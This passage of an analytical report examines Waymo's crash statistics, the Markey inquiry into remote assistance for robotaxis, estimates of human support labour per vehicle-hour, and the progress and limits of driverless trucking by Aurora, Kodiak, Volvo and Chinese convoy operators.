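Finally, the formula assumes that deaths happen independently, but vehicles that run the same software can share its faults. On one day in May, seven cars made much the same mistake for this reason. Human drivers make plenty of mistakes too, but millions of them don't start making the same one on the same day. A long safe record is therefore weak evidence against a rare condition that could affect thousands of vehicles at once.

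### What the crash rates show

Less severe crashes are much more common than deaths, so they allow a clearer comparison over the same number of miles. Waymo compares its crash record up to June 2026 with that of human drivers in the same counties, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
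| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Waymo did this analysis itself and has an interest in the result, though it publishes the underlying data for anyone to check. The human injury rate is adjusted upward for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

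The gain varies by type of crash. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, while Waymo had 15. The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, where Waymo had 88 compared with 169 for human drivers. This makes sense if many of those crashes involve someone else running into the back of a Waymo.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists, by Kusano and colleagues (2025) in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's safety page applies the same methods to nearly five times that distance, so reviewers have examined the methods but not the newest numbers.

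The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, published an independent check in July 2026. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

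Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result means very little because Collision Repair Mag gives only about 555,000 Waymo miles there, and human drivers would be expected to have about two crashes over that distance at their overall rate of about four per million miles. The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, but IIHS also counted crashes that damaged only property, and the two used different human baselines.

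More recent California filings are consistent with this. Waymo reported 201 collisions of any kind in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291, even though it drove 18% more miles. Its rate of 6.0 collisions per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters the state has published in this format.

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and the others don't disclose their mileage voluntarily. The IIHS study also left out freeways, where Waymo wasn't yet driving without a person at the wheel. The best safety evidence on driverless vehicles therefore covers passenger cars on city streets, while long-haul trucks drive most of their miles on freeways.

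## Counting the people behind a driverless fleet

Waymo's cars could call on people for help, so their low crash rates reflect the cars and their helpers together. Some helpers sit in offices and answer questions that the cars send. A larger group charges, cleans, repairs and rescues the cars in depots and on the street. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven American companies to ask how the office staff work. The replies are the fullest account of that work so far, and there is no comparable account for the depots.

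### How a remote request works

A Waymo car sends a request when its software meets something ambiguous, sometimes even when it could safely continue without an answer. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of traffic cones in an unusual pattern, where the software can't tell which lane they close. Aurora's driverless trucks have a similar arrangement, and *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as a typical reason for a truck to use it.

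At Waymo, a request goes through five steps.

1. The system passes it to a free agent whose training covers that type of question.
2. The agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the video.
3. The agent answers. The simplest requests are checks on whether the cabin is clean or someone is still inside. Harder ones ask which lane is closed. In the hardest cases the agent proposes a path for the car to follow.
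4. The car's software compares the answer with what its sensors show at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car holds off taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to ride into it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, which may come from a car in another city.

The exchange takes seconds on average. The software keeps working on the problem while it waits, and according to Waymo's letter to Markey, it resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies.

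The process is slightly different at Motional, a robotaxi company whose remote staff work in Las Vegas. Its car stops and proposes a plan, and the agent approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area. In 2022 about 90% of Motional's remote sessions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026 the share was about 6%, which the company credits to better lane changing and avoidance. These percentages don't show whether the total number of sessions rose or fell.

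If nobody answers, what happens depends on the company and the place. An Aurora truck should pull off the freeway. Zoox's vehicle can pull over by itself. Zoox also puts fewer vehicles on the road when its remote staff are too busy, so the number of remote staff can limit the size of the fleet. Motional's car stays where it stopped, and the company may send someone to it.

A Waymo car that has asked for confirmation at a dark traffic light waits for the answer. This caused problems on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told California's regulators that requests began to far exceed their normal volume at about 5 p.m., replies slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service an hour later. Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, though traffic and other ordinary causes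 explain some of them. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, so somebody had to go and move the car in up to about 60 cases.

### Remote driving

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets its staff drive a car remotely on public roads. Tesla describes this in its letter as a last resort. The operator can take over only when the car's speed is 2 mph or less, and the system then caps the speed at 10 mph. This is meant to move a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for a Tesla employee or the emergency services to arrive. Operators can also nudge a car forwards or backwards, reboot its systems, and change its route.

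Waymo has a much narrower tool for cars that stop on a fast road in the lane next to the shoulder. An agent can prompt the car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Some Chinese companies rely more on remote driving. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter that defends Waymo's approach, names Baidu and WeRide as examples.

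Critics think the distinction between advice and driving matters less than the companies suggest. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2026) argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers in some sense, and that the real issue is whether the car and its helper are safe enough together. Koopman is right about safety, and crash rates already measure the car and helper together. The distinction is still somewhat useful for counting labour, because a remote driver must attend to one car for as long as it moves, while an adviser can deal with dozens of cars in an hour.

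### What the Markey inquiry found

| Company | Where its remote staff work | Remote driving? | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility (shuttles) | Michigan | No | 100 to 140, or 500 at worst |
| Motional (robotaxis) | Nevada | No | 300 from the car, 80 back to it |
| Nuro (self-driving systems) | United States | No | 200 |
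| Tesla (robotaxis) | Texas and California | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo (robotaxis) | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox (robotaxis) | United States | No | 333 at worst |

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collects these answers. Its main finding is that all seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, and May Mobility argued that such numbers aren't comparable between companies. The office takes the refusals as a sign that the cars may be less autonomous than advertised. That is possible, but a company whose staff very rarely intervene would also have a reason to keep the rate from rivals.

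The office also objects to the delays, citing research that suggests a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that there is no equivalent research on remote assistance. The extra tenth of a second for agents in the Philippines is small compared with the seconds an agent needs to look at a scene and answer, and the car keeps control throughout. Delay matters much more for Tesla, whose staff can steer the car. Tesla didn't disclose its delay, but at 10 mph a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

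The best evidence against the companies is a case in Austin, described in the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus on the morning of 12 January 2026 and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove past it. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

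All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's car could reject a path with a cyclist in it because its own sensors contradicted the advice. In Austin the software had queried the agent because its own assessment was uncertain, so it had no firm basis for overruling the answer. The ability to reject advice therefore protects much less against a wrong answer to a question than against a bad path.

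Human error is the simplest explanation, although the NTSB had not yet determined the cause. Markey's office wondered whether a slow connection or an agent without a US driving licence was to blame, but neither seems likely, since the agent was in Michigan and Waymo's staff without US licences work in the Philippines. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

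### How much remote help the cars use

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the only public staffing figure for a large fleet. As of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for 3,000 vehicles that drove over 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week.

70 agents × 24 hours × 7 days = 11,760 agent-hours a week

11,760 hours ÷ 400,000 rides = 0.029 hours, or about 1.8 minutes a ride

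With 70 agents on duty, there is one agent for every 43 cars, or one agent-hour for every 340 miles driven. Keeping 70 people on duty day and night takes nearly 300 full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and training.

The 1.8 minutes include the time agents spend waiting for requests, so the average ride gets less help than that. The figure may also be out of date, since the trade newsletter EVwire reported roughly 500,000 rides a week in August. With the same 70 agents, that would be 1.4 minutes a ride, but Waymo hasn't published a newer count of agents.

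California's mandatory filings contain some of the information that the companies refused to give Markey. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops with remote assistance over 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026. That is about one stop every 206 miles, or one every 25 rides.

The figure probably uses the CPUC's definition of a "stoppage event", in which the car has stopped, can't proceed without outside help, and stays put for at least 30 seconds. If so, the total leaves out every request that an agent answered quickly or that the car sent while moving, and the true number of requests is higher, perhaps many times higher. Waymo objects that only an expert reviewing each stop can tell whether the car really needed help, which would make the count of necessary stops too high.

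The two sources can be combined only roughly, because the California rate comes from a later period than the staffing figure. At 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would make about 19,600 stops. Dividing the 11,760 agent-hours by that number gives 36 minutes of staff time per stop. A typical stop is very unlikely to take nearly that long. If it took five minutes, the stops would fill only 14% of the agents' time, and the rest would go on shorter requests, dealing with collisions and the police, and waiting. Some waiting is unavoidable, because a fleet needs spare agents for surges like the one during the December power cut, when there were more requests than the available staff could answer.

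Waymo told Markey that better software had materially cut the number of requests per mile. The rate of stops in California was the same in the second and third quarters of 2026, so any improvement either came earlier or affected the short requests that the state doesn't count.

The figures reported for Cruise, General Motors' now-closed robotaxi company, look far worse. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that the company had about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Cruise's chief executive at the time, Kyle Vogt, put remote assistance at 2% to 4% of driving time. The definitions differ too much to treat Waymo's 206 miles as a forty- to eightyfold improvement on Cruise's 2.5 to 5. Cruise's figure appears to include every remote session, even those lasting a few seconds, while California's leaves those short sessions out.

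### The work on the ground

Even less is publicly known about depot work, partly because contractors do much of it. Avomo, a Spanish fleet-management company, handles maintenance, charging, cleaning and depot operations for Waymo in Austin and Atlanta, according to *Waymo hits 500k rides* in the trade newsletter AV Fleet Tech. A count of Waymo's own employees would leave out Avomo's workers.

In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed an anonymous contractor in San Francisco who worked at several Waymo depots in July 2026. King (2026), in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, adds that the contractor's employer was the transport company Transdev, the job paid $29 an hour after a week's training, and staff moved between depots. The worker's complaints were mainly about what passengers leave behind when there is no driver to deter them. A driver would also have been the first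 to notice a mess. This is one person's account in a publication openly hostile to Waymo, but the work it describes is hard to dispute.

Waymo readily discusses this labour when the subject is jobs. In its letter to Markey, it lists mechanics, electricians who build and maintain the chargers, specialists who prepare cars for passengers, security staff, and facilities managers, and says that its remote agents are few by comparison. In *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs* (Burleigh, 2026), co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana similarly argued that people would still have to change tyres and calibrate sensors. Neither source gives the number of depot staff per car.

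People also have to go out to cars that get stuck. Waymo tells riders that its roadside team will reach a stranded car within a few minutes and drive it to their destination. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Police then went to the scene. TechCrunch reported in February 2026 that Waymo was paying DoorDash delivery workers in Atlanta to shut car doors that passengers had left open.

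The clearest evidence of automation around the depots is in moving the cars. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025) describes new cars that drive themselves out of the factory in Arizona and pick up their first Phoenix passengers less than 30 minutes later, which saves the labour of ferrying them. Cars for other cities go by transporter and need a few hours at the local depot. Plugging in, wiping sensors, vacuuming and changing tyres are separate jobs, and according to Waymo's own list of depot staff, people were still preparing its cars in 2026.

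An industry figure of 190 workers per 1,000 vehicles doesn't seem to measure the staff needed to run an existing fleet. AllMind, a site that summarises financial news, attributes it to a study by Chamber of Progress, a lobby group for technology companies. The study estimates that deploying 9 million automated vehicles over 15 years would create 114,000 jobs. The deployment averages 600,000 vehicles a year, and 190 workers for every 1,000 of those is exactly 114,000. The ratio therefore seems to apply to each year's new vehicles and to include the people who build them. Spread across all 9 million vehicles, 114,000 jobs would be about 13 per 1,000, fewer than the remote staff alone that Waymo needed in February.

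### Estimating support hours per vehicle-hour

The ratio has to be calculated from separate figures. Waymo's February fleet is the best starting point because its mileage, vehicle count and remote staff count all come from the same week.

The first step is to turn miles into hours. Four million miles a week across 3,000 cars is 1,333 miles per car. If the cars average 15 mph, including time at traffic lights, each operates for 89 hours a week, or nearly 13 hours a day. At 10 mph it would be 133 hours a week, and at 20 mph, 67.

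The next step is to estimate the hours of human work that each car needs per week. Only the remote-assistance figure comes from published data, and the rest are assumptions.

- Charging and cleaning: a car visits the depot twice a day, and each visit takes 20 minutes of someone's time. The low case is one visit of 15 minutes, and the high case is three of 30.
- Repair, tyres and sensor care: one full-time technician looks after 25 cars. The range is 50 cars down to 10.
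- Recovery: at California's rate, a car makes about 6.5 assisted stops a week. Suppose 2% need someone to spend an hour going out to the car, with a range of 1% to 4%. The high case uses the share from the San Francisco power cut.
- Dispatch, supervision, security and rider support: each of the six cities has six posts that are staffed day and night. The range is three to twelve.

| Hours of work per car per week | Low | Middle | High |
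|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Charging and cleaning | 1.8 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| Repair, tyres and sensor care | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Recovery | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Dispatch, supervision, security and rider support | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | 7.6 | 12.3 | 22.7 |
| Hours the car operates | 133 | 89 | 67 |
| Support hours per vehicle-hour | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

The middle estimate is about 0.14 support hours per vehicle-hour, or one hour of human work for every seven hours a car operates. A taxi with a driver needs a full hour of driving per vehicle-hour, plus most of the same cleaning and repair. Even the high estimate of 0.34 would mean Waymo had removed about two thirds of the labour.

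For the whole fleet, the middle estimate comes to roughly 900 full-time workers, and the high one to about 1,700. Waymo says it is creating "thousands of jobs", but that includes test drivers and depot builders. The estimates exclude both groups, along with software engineers and mapmakers. Cruise's reported 1.5 workers per vehicle would be 60 hours of work a week for each car, or about 0.7 support hours per vehicle-hour if its cars ran as many hours as Waymo's. The gap between the two companies is plausible, because a small fleet that is new to its first cities should need many more support hours per vehicle-hour than a large one.

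The estimate depends most on the minutes spent on each depot visit, which are also the least documented input. Ten more minutes per visit would add 2.3 hours a week per car, more than the assumed repair work. Watching a busy depot for half an hour would improve the estimate more than any further detail about remote agents.

Remote assistance makes up about a third of the middle estimate. Better software could take over this part soonest, since much of it is looking at a picture and answering a question. If software answered every request, the ratio would fall only from 0.14 to about 0.09. Most of the remaining hours are physical work at the depot, which has to happen in the same city as the cars, whereas a remote agent can answer questions about cars in Phoenix from Manila or Michigan.

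## Judging driverless trucks on highways

A robotaxi that breaks down is usually a few minutes from its depot, while a highway truck may be a hundred miles from one. The driving looks easier for a truck, which mostly follows a known freeway. Paxton (2026) makes the same observation in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* and describes the sector in the early 2020s as a graveyard of failed start-ups. Waymo stopped developing trucks in 2023 to concentrate on taxis.

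One difficulty is weight, since a loaded American tractor-trailer can weigh 80,000 pounds, about twenty times as much as a car. US brake rules require most loaded tractors to stop from 60 mph within 250 feet on a dry test track, while a typical new car needs about 130 feet. If the driving system takes one second to detect an obstacle and apply the brakes, the truck travels about 340 feet in all. On a wet road with half the grip, it travels nearly 600 feet. A truck that swerves sharply may also jackknife or roll over, so the system has to detect a stopped car early enough to change lanes gently.

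Seeing that far ahead takes better sensors than a taxi needs in town. Aurora, the company that has gone furthest with driverless trucks on American highways, says its newest lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) has a range of one kilometre, which gives a truck travelling at 66 mph about 34 seconds of warning. A dark strip of tyre on the road reflects much less light than a car does, so the truck will probably detect it later.

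Stopping safely is also harder for a truck. A robotaxi in trouble can often just stop, at worst blocking a city street. A 70-foot truck stopped in a freeway lane seriously endangers everyone behind it, so it has to keep driving to a wide enough shoulder, even if something important has just failed. That takes backup brakes, steering and power, which ordinary trucks don't have and which the truck's manufacturer has to help design. Trucking start-ups therefore depend on manufacturers in a way that Waymo mostly doesn't, because it fits its system to passenger cars.

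The industry usually simplifies the problem by leaving city driving to people. A human driver takes the loaded trailer to a terminal beside the freeway, a driverless tractor hauls it to another terminal, and a second driver delivers it. If each local leg takes an hour, automation would remove four of the six hours of driving on the 240 miles from Dallas to Houston, and almost 17 of the 19 hours on the thousand miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix. This arrangement therefore saves much more labour on long routes, but most American freight doesn't travel a thousand miles.

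Aurora is now trying to skip the terminals. In July 2026 its trucks were serving two customer sites directly, and the company expected journeys between customers' own facilities to bring in most of its 2026 revenue. One customer, Detmar Logistics, uses the trucks on Interstate 20 to carry sand for oil wells between a mine at Monahans, Texas, and Detmar's base in Midland.

### One load from Fort Worth to Phoenix

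The table follows a trailer on the longer route, with the people who did each job in mid-2026.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Bring the trailer to the terminal | A human driver |
| Connect the trailer, brake lines and cables, and inspect the truck | Terminal staff |
| Drive on the freeway | Aurora's system, with remote assistants on call |
| Pass through a weigh station | Aurora's system, in tests with a safety operator aboard |
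| Refuel | Truck-stop staff, while the system drives in and out |
| Deal with a breakdown | A mechanic or tow crew who travels to the truck |
| Take the trailer to the customer | Terminal staff uncouple it and a human driver delivers it |

A driver normally inspects the truck before setting off. For driverless trucks, trained staff do this instead under a programme from the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which writes the inspection standards that North American police use. They examine the truck before it leaves the terminal and at intervals on a long trip, and the truck can then signal to officers along the route that it has passed.

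Weigh stations and fuel are less settled. Aurora had recently begun supervised tests of both, according to its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). By July it was running pilots in which truck-stop staff filled the tank, and it planned to notify them automatically of each arrival so that they could secure the truck, fuel it and release it. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, argues that trucks have an advantage over robotaxis here because the truck stops already exist. That is a good argument about cost, but the plan still needs an attendant at every stop.

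Even so, the people in the table could work few hours compared with the hours of driving that automation replaces. If connecting and inspecting take an hour at each end and refuelling takes 20 minutes, that is 2.3 hours of work for nearly 17 hours on the road, or 0.14 support hours per vehicle-hour. Remote assistance, repairs and breakdowns would add to that. Aurora has the real figure but hasn't published it. When an analyst asked in July about the cost of remote and on-site support, Urmson mentioned "positive trends" and gave no number.

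### What Aurora's 440,000 miles contained

Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in the spring of 2025. A couple of weeks later Paccar, which makes its Peterbilt trucks, asked it to put people back in the cabs, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora calls these people observers. Trucking Dive reported that Paccar was worried about prototype parts in the trucks.

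It went on counting the miles as driverless.

| Date | Driverless miles since launch | Approximate miles added per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 100,000 | 17,000 |
| January 2026 | 250,000 | 50,000 |
| April 2026 | 370,000 | 40,000 to 50,000 |
| End of June 2026 | Nearly 440,000 | 30,000 |

The trucks ran with empty cabs for at most the first couple of weeks. The miles driven after that are fair evidence about the software, provided the observers left the driving alone, but they saved no labour because every truck still carried one person.

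Aurora also added miles more slowly in the spring of 2026 than in the winter, whenever in April it passed 370,000, though this is hard to see from the totals. The shareholder letter attributes the growth up to April to heavy use of "a leaner active fleet", meaning fewer trucks were running. The trucks Aurora operated for the carrier Werner each averaged more than 4,000 miles a week. At that rate, two trucks could have driven all the miles Aurora added between April and June.

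Most of Aurora's freight still moved with a safety operator. By the end of April, Aurora had driven more than 5.3 million commercial miles, about 7% of them driverless. Its second-quarter revenue from driverless and supervised loads together was $2 million. Aurora charges a little over $2 a mile when it runs the whole service, which suggests it drove under a million miles that quarter, roughly a tenth of them driverless.

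In July 2026 Aurora introduced a second generation of its equipment, on tractors from a different manufacturer, International, that are meant to run without the observer. Aurora's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports that on 29 July about 25 trucks were operating, and that "a handful" of them were the new ones, which ran without a person behind the wheel. So a little over a year after the launch, only a handful of Aurora's trucks could have been running with nobody aboard. The phrase "behind the wheel" doesn't strictly exclude someone in the passenger seat.

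Aurora expected 20 to 25 of the new trucks to be running by the end of September and about 200 by the end of the year. In May it had promised "over 200". When a Bernstein analyst raised the change, the chief financial officer, David Maday, replied that the company could go higher and that nobody should read much into it. Another analyst pointed out that Roush, the firm that fits Aurora's equipment, was due to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year, or 250 a quarter, in October. Urmson answered that a new production line takes time to speed up. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) gave the end of the year as the date for reaching that rate. The later Roush reaches it, the harder it will be for Aurora to have 200 trucks running by the end of the year. Aurora will also need some of the finished trucks as spares or for development.

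Aurora has strong reasons to present its progress well. It made an operating loss of $266 million in the second quarter of 2026 and raised $215 million that quarter by selling new shares. It had earlier aimed to have ten trucks operating without drivers by the end of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025).

The company also reports no collisions "attributed" to its system, but this is weak evidence of safety. American heavy trucks have roughly 1.5 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to federal figures from the early 2020s, so human drivers would average about 0.7 crashes in 440,000 miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have no crashes over that distance about half the time. The mileage is also far short of the 275 million miles that RAND calculated for judging deaths.

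### Kodiak, Volvo and the others

Kodiak's driverless trucks started in the Permian Basin, the oil region of west Texas and New Mexico, where they carry sand to oil wells for Atlas Energy Solutions, largely on private roads. By the end of September 2025, ten were running without a driver, twice as many as three months earlier, and Atlas had committed to 100, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The roads are rough but have little traffic, and a truck that stops there blocks other sand trucks instead of a freeway. The trucks haul real freight with no one in the cab, but the operation is weak evidence about highways, and its miles shouldn't be included in comparisons with public road traffic.

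Kodiak has also arranged to use remote-driving technology from the German company Vay when a truck needs help at low speed. It planned to start driverless long-haul service in the second half of 2026, which would take it into the conditions that Aurora's trucks already face. In October, FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that Kodiak's founder was prioritizing highway applications.

Volvo is the manufacturer to watch because it is building a truck with the backup systems already installed. Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which runs its freight service, uses Aurora's driving system and had signed up customers by July 2026, including the logistics company DSV. Its loads are supervised until it removes the driver, which it plans to do in the first quarter of 2027. It plans to have more than 300 driverless trucks by the end of that year. Counting Volvo's trucks and Aurora's separately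 could count the same technology, and some of the same miles, twice.

Waabi, a Canadian company, had aimed to launch driverless trucks by the end of 2025 and chose the same Volvo truck, so its schedule depends on Volvo's as well. Bot Auto, a Houston start-up, avoided some of that dependence by modifying and running its own trucks, and in July 2025 it completed a test on public roads with nobody in the cab. One run shows that a company is willing to try driverless trucking, but it is very weak evidence that the company can run a regular service. PlusAI, another developer, plans a commercial launch in 2027, according to Insider Monkey's *PlusAI Picked a SPAC to Fund Its 2027 Autonomous-Truck Launch*.

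Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, said on 28 July 2026 that the company still had no plans to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks. Paccar builds both Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, so its caution holds back more than one developer's plans.

### Convoys in China

Some Chinese companies use one driver for several trucks. The driver leads a convoy in the first truck, and trucks with empty cabs follow. Pony.ai, better known for robotaxis, got permission in late 2024 to test such convoys on expressways around Beijing and Tianjin. KargoBot, a freight company that grew out of the ride-hailing firm DiDi, has used them to carry bulk goods in Inner Mongolia.

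In a convoy, the lead driver makes some decisions for the trucks behind, such as which lane to take, how to get through roadworks and when to stop. The following trucks still have to handle cars cutting in between them. Convoys also need several loads going the same way at the same time, which suits coal and containers much better than mixed deliveries.

Trucks that follow a human-driven lead truck count as driverless under the strict definition, since nobody is aboard or behind them. But the lead driver's time belongs in the labour figure. One driver leading four empty-cab trucks adds 0.25 support hours for each driverless truck-hour, and driving labour for the five loads falls by 80%. That reduction doesn't mean the freight could run without people, because none of the five loads can leave without the lead driver.

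Most Chinese trucks sold as "intelligent" still have a driver. Inceptio, for example, has reported hundreds of millions of kilometres from trucks that steer and manage speed on the highway, with a driver in the seat throughout. Its total is far larger than Aurora's, but none of it is driverless.

### Warning triangles and federal rules

When a truck in the United States stops on a highway or its shoulder for anything other than traffic, federal rules require the driver to set out warning devices within ten minutes, and a truck with nobody aboard has no one to do this. On a divided highway, the devices are usually three reflective triangles, one near the truck and the others about 100 and 200 feet back towards oncoming traffic.

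In 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which was still working on trucks then, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration to let them use flashing beacons on the cab instead of placing warning triangles on the road around a stopped truck. The agency refused in December 2024, saying they hadn't shown that beacons were as safe, and Aurora sued. In October 2025 the agency gave Aurora a temporary waiver.

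Beacons on the truck start flashing at once, and nobody has to walk along a freeway in the dark to switch them on. Triangles may take ten minutes to appear, and one placed 200 feet back gives a driver at 65 mph only about two seconds of extra warning. But a triangle can stand before a bend or crest that hides the truck and its beacons from approaching drivers. The case for beacons is therefore strong on a straight Texas interstate and weaker on a mountain road, and a sensible rule might treat the two kinds of road differently.

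Without the waiver, a company would need staff who could reach any stopped truck within ten minutes, which at 65 mph means someone within about eleven miles. Covering the 240 miles between Dallas and Houston would take around eleven people on standby at all times, or more than 260 hours of work a day, which is as much as the driving time of about 65 trips. A small fleet that kept these people on standby would employ more people than it replaced.

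In May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, which would explicitly allow cab-mounted beacons and create a national framework for driverless trucks. As of late July it was not yet law. The US Department of Transportation has accepted since 2018 that a commercial "driver" need not always be human, but states still set many of the rules for their roads, so a truck going from Texas to California has to follow the rules of each state on the way.

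California was the largest gap in the area open to heavy driverless trucks until it adopted rules for them in 2026. In August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reported that Aurora and Kodiak had received the first permits. Aurora applied to test with drivers aboard, so the permits don't put trucks without drivers on Californian roads.

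### How small the share is

Aurora tells investors that a truck with a human driver covers 100,000 to 125,000 miles a year, according to Yahoo Finance's *Aurora Innovation Touts 250K Incident-Free Driverless Miles, Targets 200+ Trucks in 2026*. Aurora's trucks drove 440,000 driverless miles in 14 months, about as many as four human-driven trucks cover in a year.

American combination trucks, which have a tractor and a trailer, drove roughly 195 billion miles a year in the early 2020s, according to the Federal Highway Administration. Even if Aurora had driven all of its 440,000 miles in a single year, that would be about one in every 440,000 of the miles those trucks drove.

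Aurora says its trucks could cover more than twice the distance of human-driven trucks because they don't have to sleep. There is some evidence for this. Its busiest truck drove nearly 18,000 miles in one month in 2025, according to the *AUR Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). That averages about 600 miles a day, or ten hours at 60 mph. A person may legally drive eleven hours in a shift, but couldn't do it thirty days in a row and spends a lot of time waiting for loads. The gain so far has come from working every day, though the truck was still parked for more than half of the time.

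The next table applies Aurora's own rate of 225,000 miles a year per truck to the plans that companies have announced.

| Fleet | Miles a year | Share of 195 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 200 trucks, Aurora's target for the end of 2026 | 45 million | 0.02% |
| 1,500 trucks, if Roush builds 1,000 more and Volvo adds 300 in 2027 | 340 million | 0.17% |
| About 8,700 trucks | 1.95 billion | 1% |

The middle row is a generous estimate because it assumes every truck works at full rate for a whole year and no plan is delayed. Aurora expects its addressable market, the freight it could in principle serve, to reach 60 billion miles by 2028. Serving all of it would take about 267,000 trucks, which Roush's line would need more than 250 years to build. The forecast therefore depends on truck makers such as Volvo and Paccar producing driverless models in ordinary factories.

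Money will probably matter more than software in deciding how fast driverless trucking grows. Aurora plans to charge carriers about $0.85 a mile to use its driving system in their own trucks, against roughly $1.00 for a human driver. Hirschbach, a large carrier, has signed a memorandum to take 500 trucks over 2027 and 2028, but the two companies were still negotiating the binding contract in July. Aurora told investors in October that 2027 revenue would be 150% above its late-2026 level. If that level is the $80 million a year that Aurora associates with 200 trucks, the forecast is about $200 million. Aurora could earn that from 100 million miles at $2 each or about 235 million at $0.85, so revenue alone won't be enough to work out how many trucks are running once the pricing changes.

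### Signs of real scale

Weekly mileage is the quickest check. Two hundred trucks at 4,000 miles a week would drive 800,000 miles, nearly twice what Aurora drove in its first 14 months. If the cumulative total isn't rising at roughly that pace in early 2027, either Aurora has fewer trucks than that or they are mostly parked. Aurora's guidance implies revenue of about $8 million for the last quarter of 2026, which at $2 a mile is 4 million miles, including supervised miles.

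A company would also have to report every quarter how many of its trucks run with nobody aboard and how many carry observers. If Paccar agreed to let its trucks run with empty cabs, that would be stronger evidence than any mileage announcement, because a manufacturer faces its own liability and has much less to gain from optimism.

Weather is another test of driverless trucks. Aurora's trucks already drive at night and in rain, and the company had been extending them to heavier rain and complicated roadworks. It hoped to add light snow and cold conditions towards the end of 2026, but in May its 12 routes were all in Texas, Oklahoma, New Mexico and Arizona. Aurora can now open new routes there quickly, and Dallas to Laredo took six weeks from the first supervised runs to approval for driverless ones. A winter of regular service through Chicago or Denver would show whether it can open routes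 as quickly where ice closes roads.

The most useful figure for judging whether driverless trucks could supply power stations and data centres would be the hours of human support needed per truck-hour, including the work of inspectors, fuel attendants and breakdown crews. No trucking company publishes this figure. It is easier to check whether a truck can make a thousand-mile trip, including a weigh station and a fuel stop, with no safety operator aboard at any point. In July 2026, Aurora was still testing the weigh station and the fuel stop with a safety operator in the cab.

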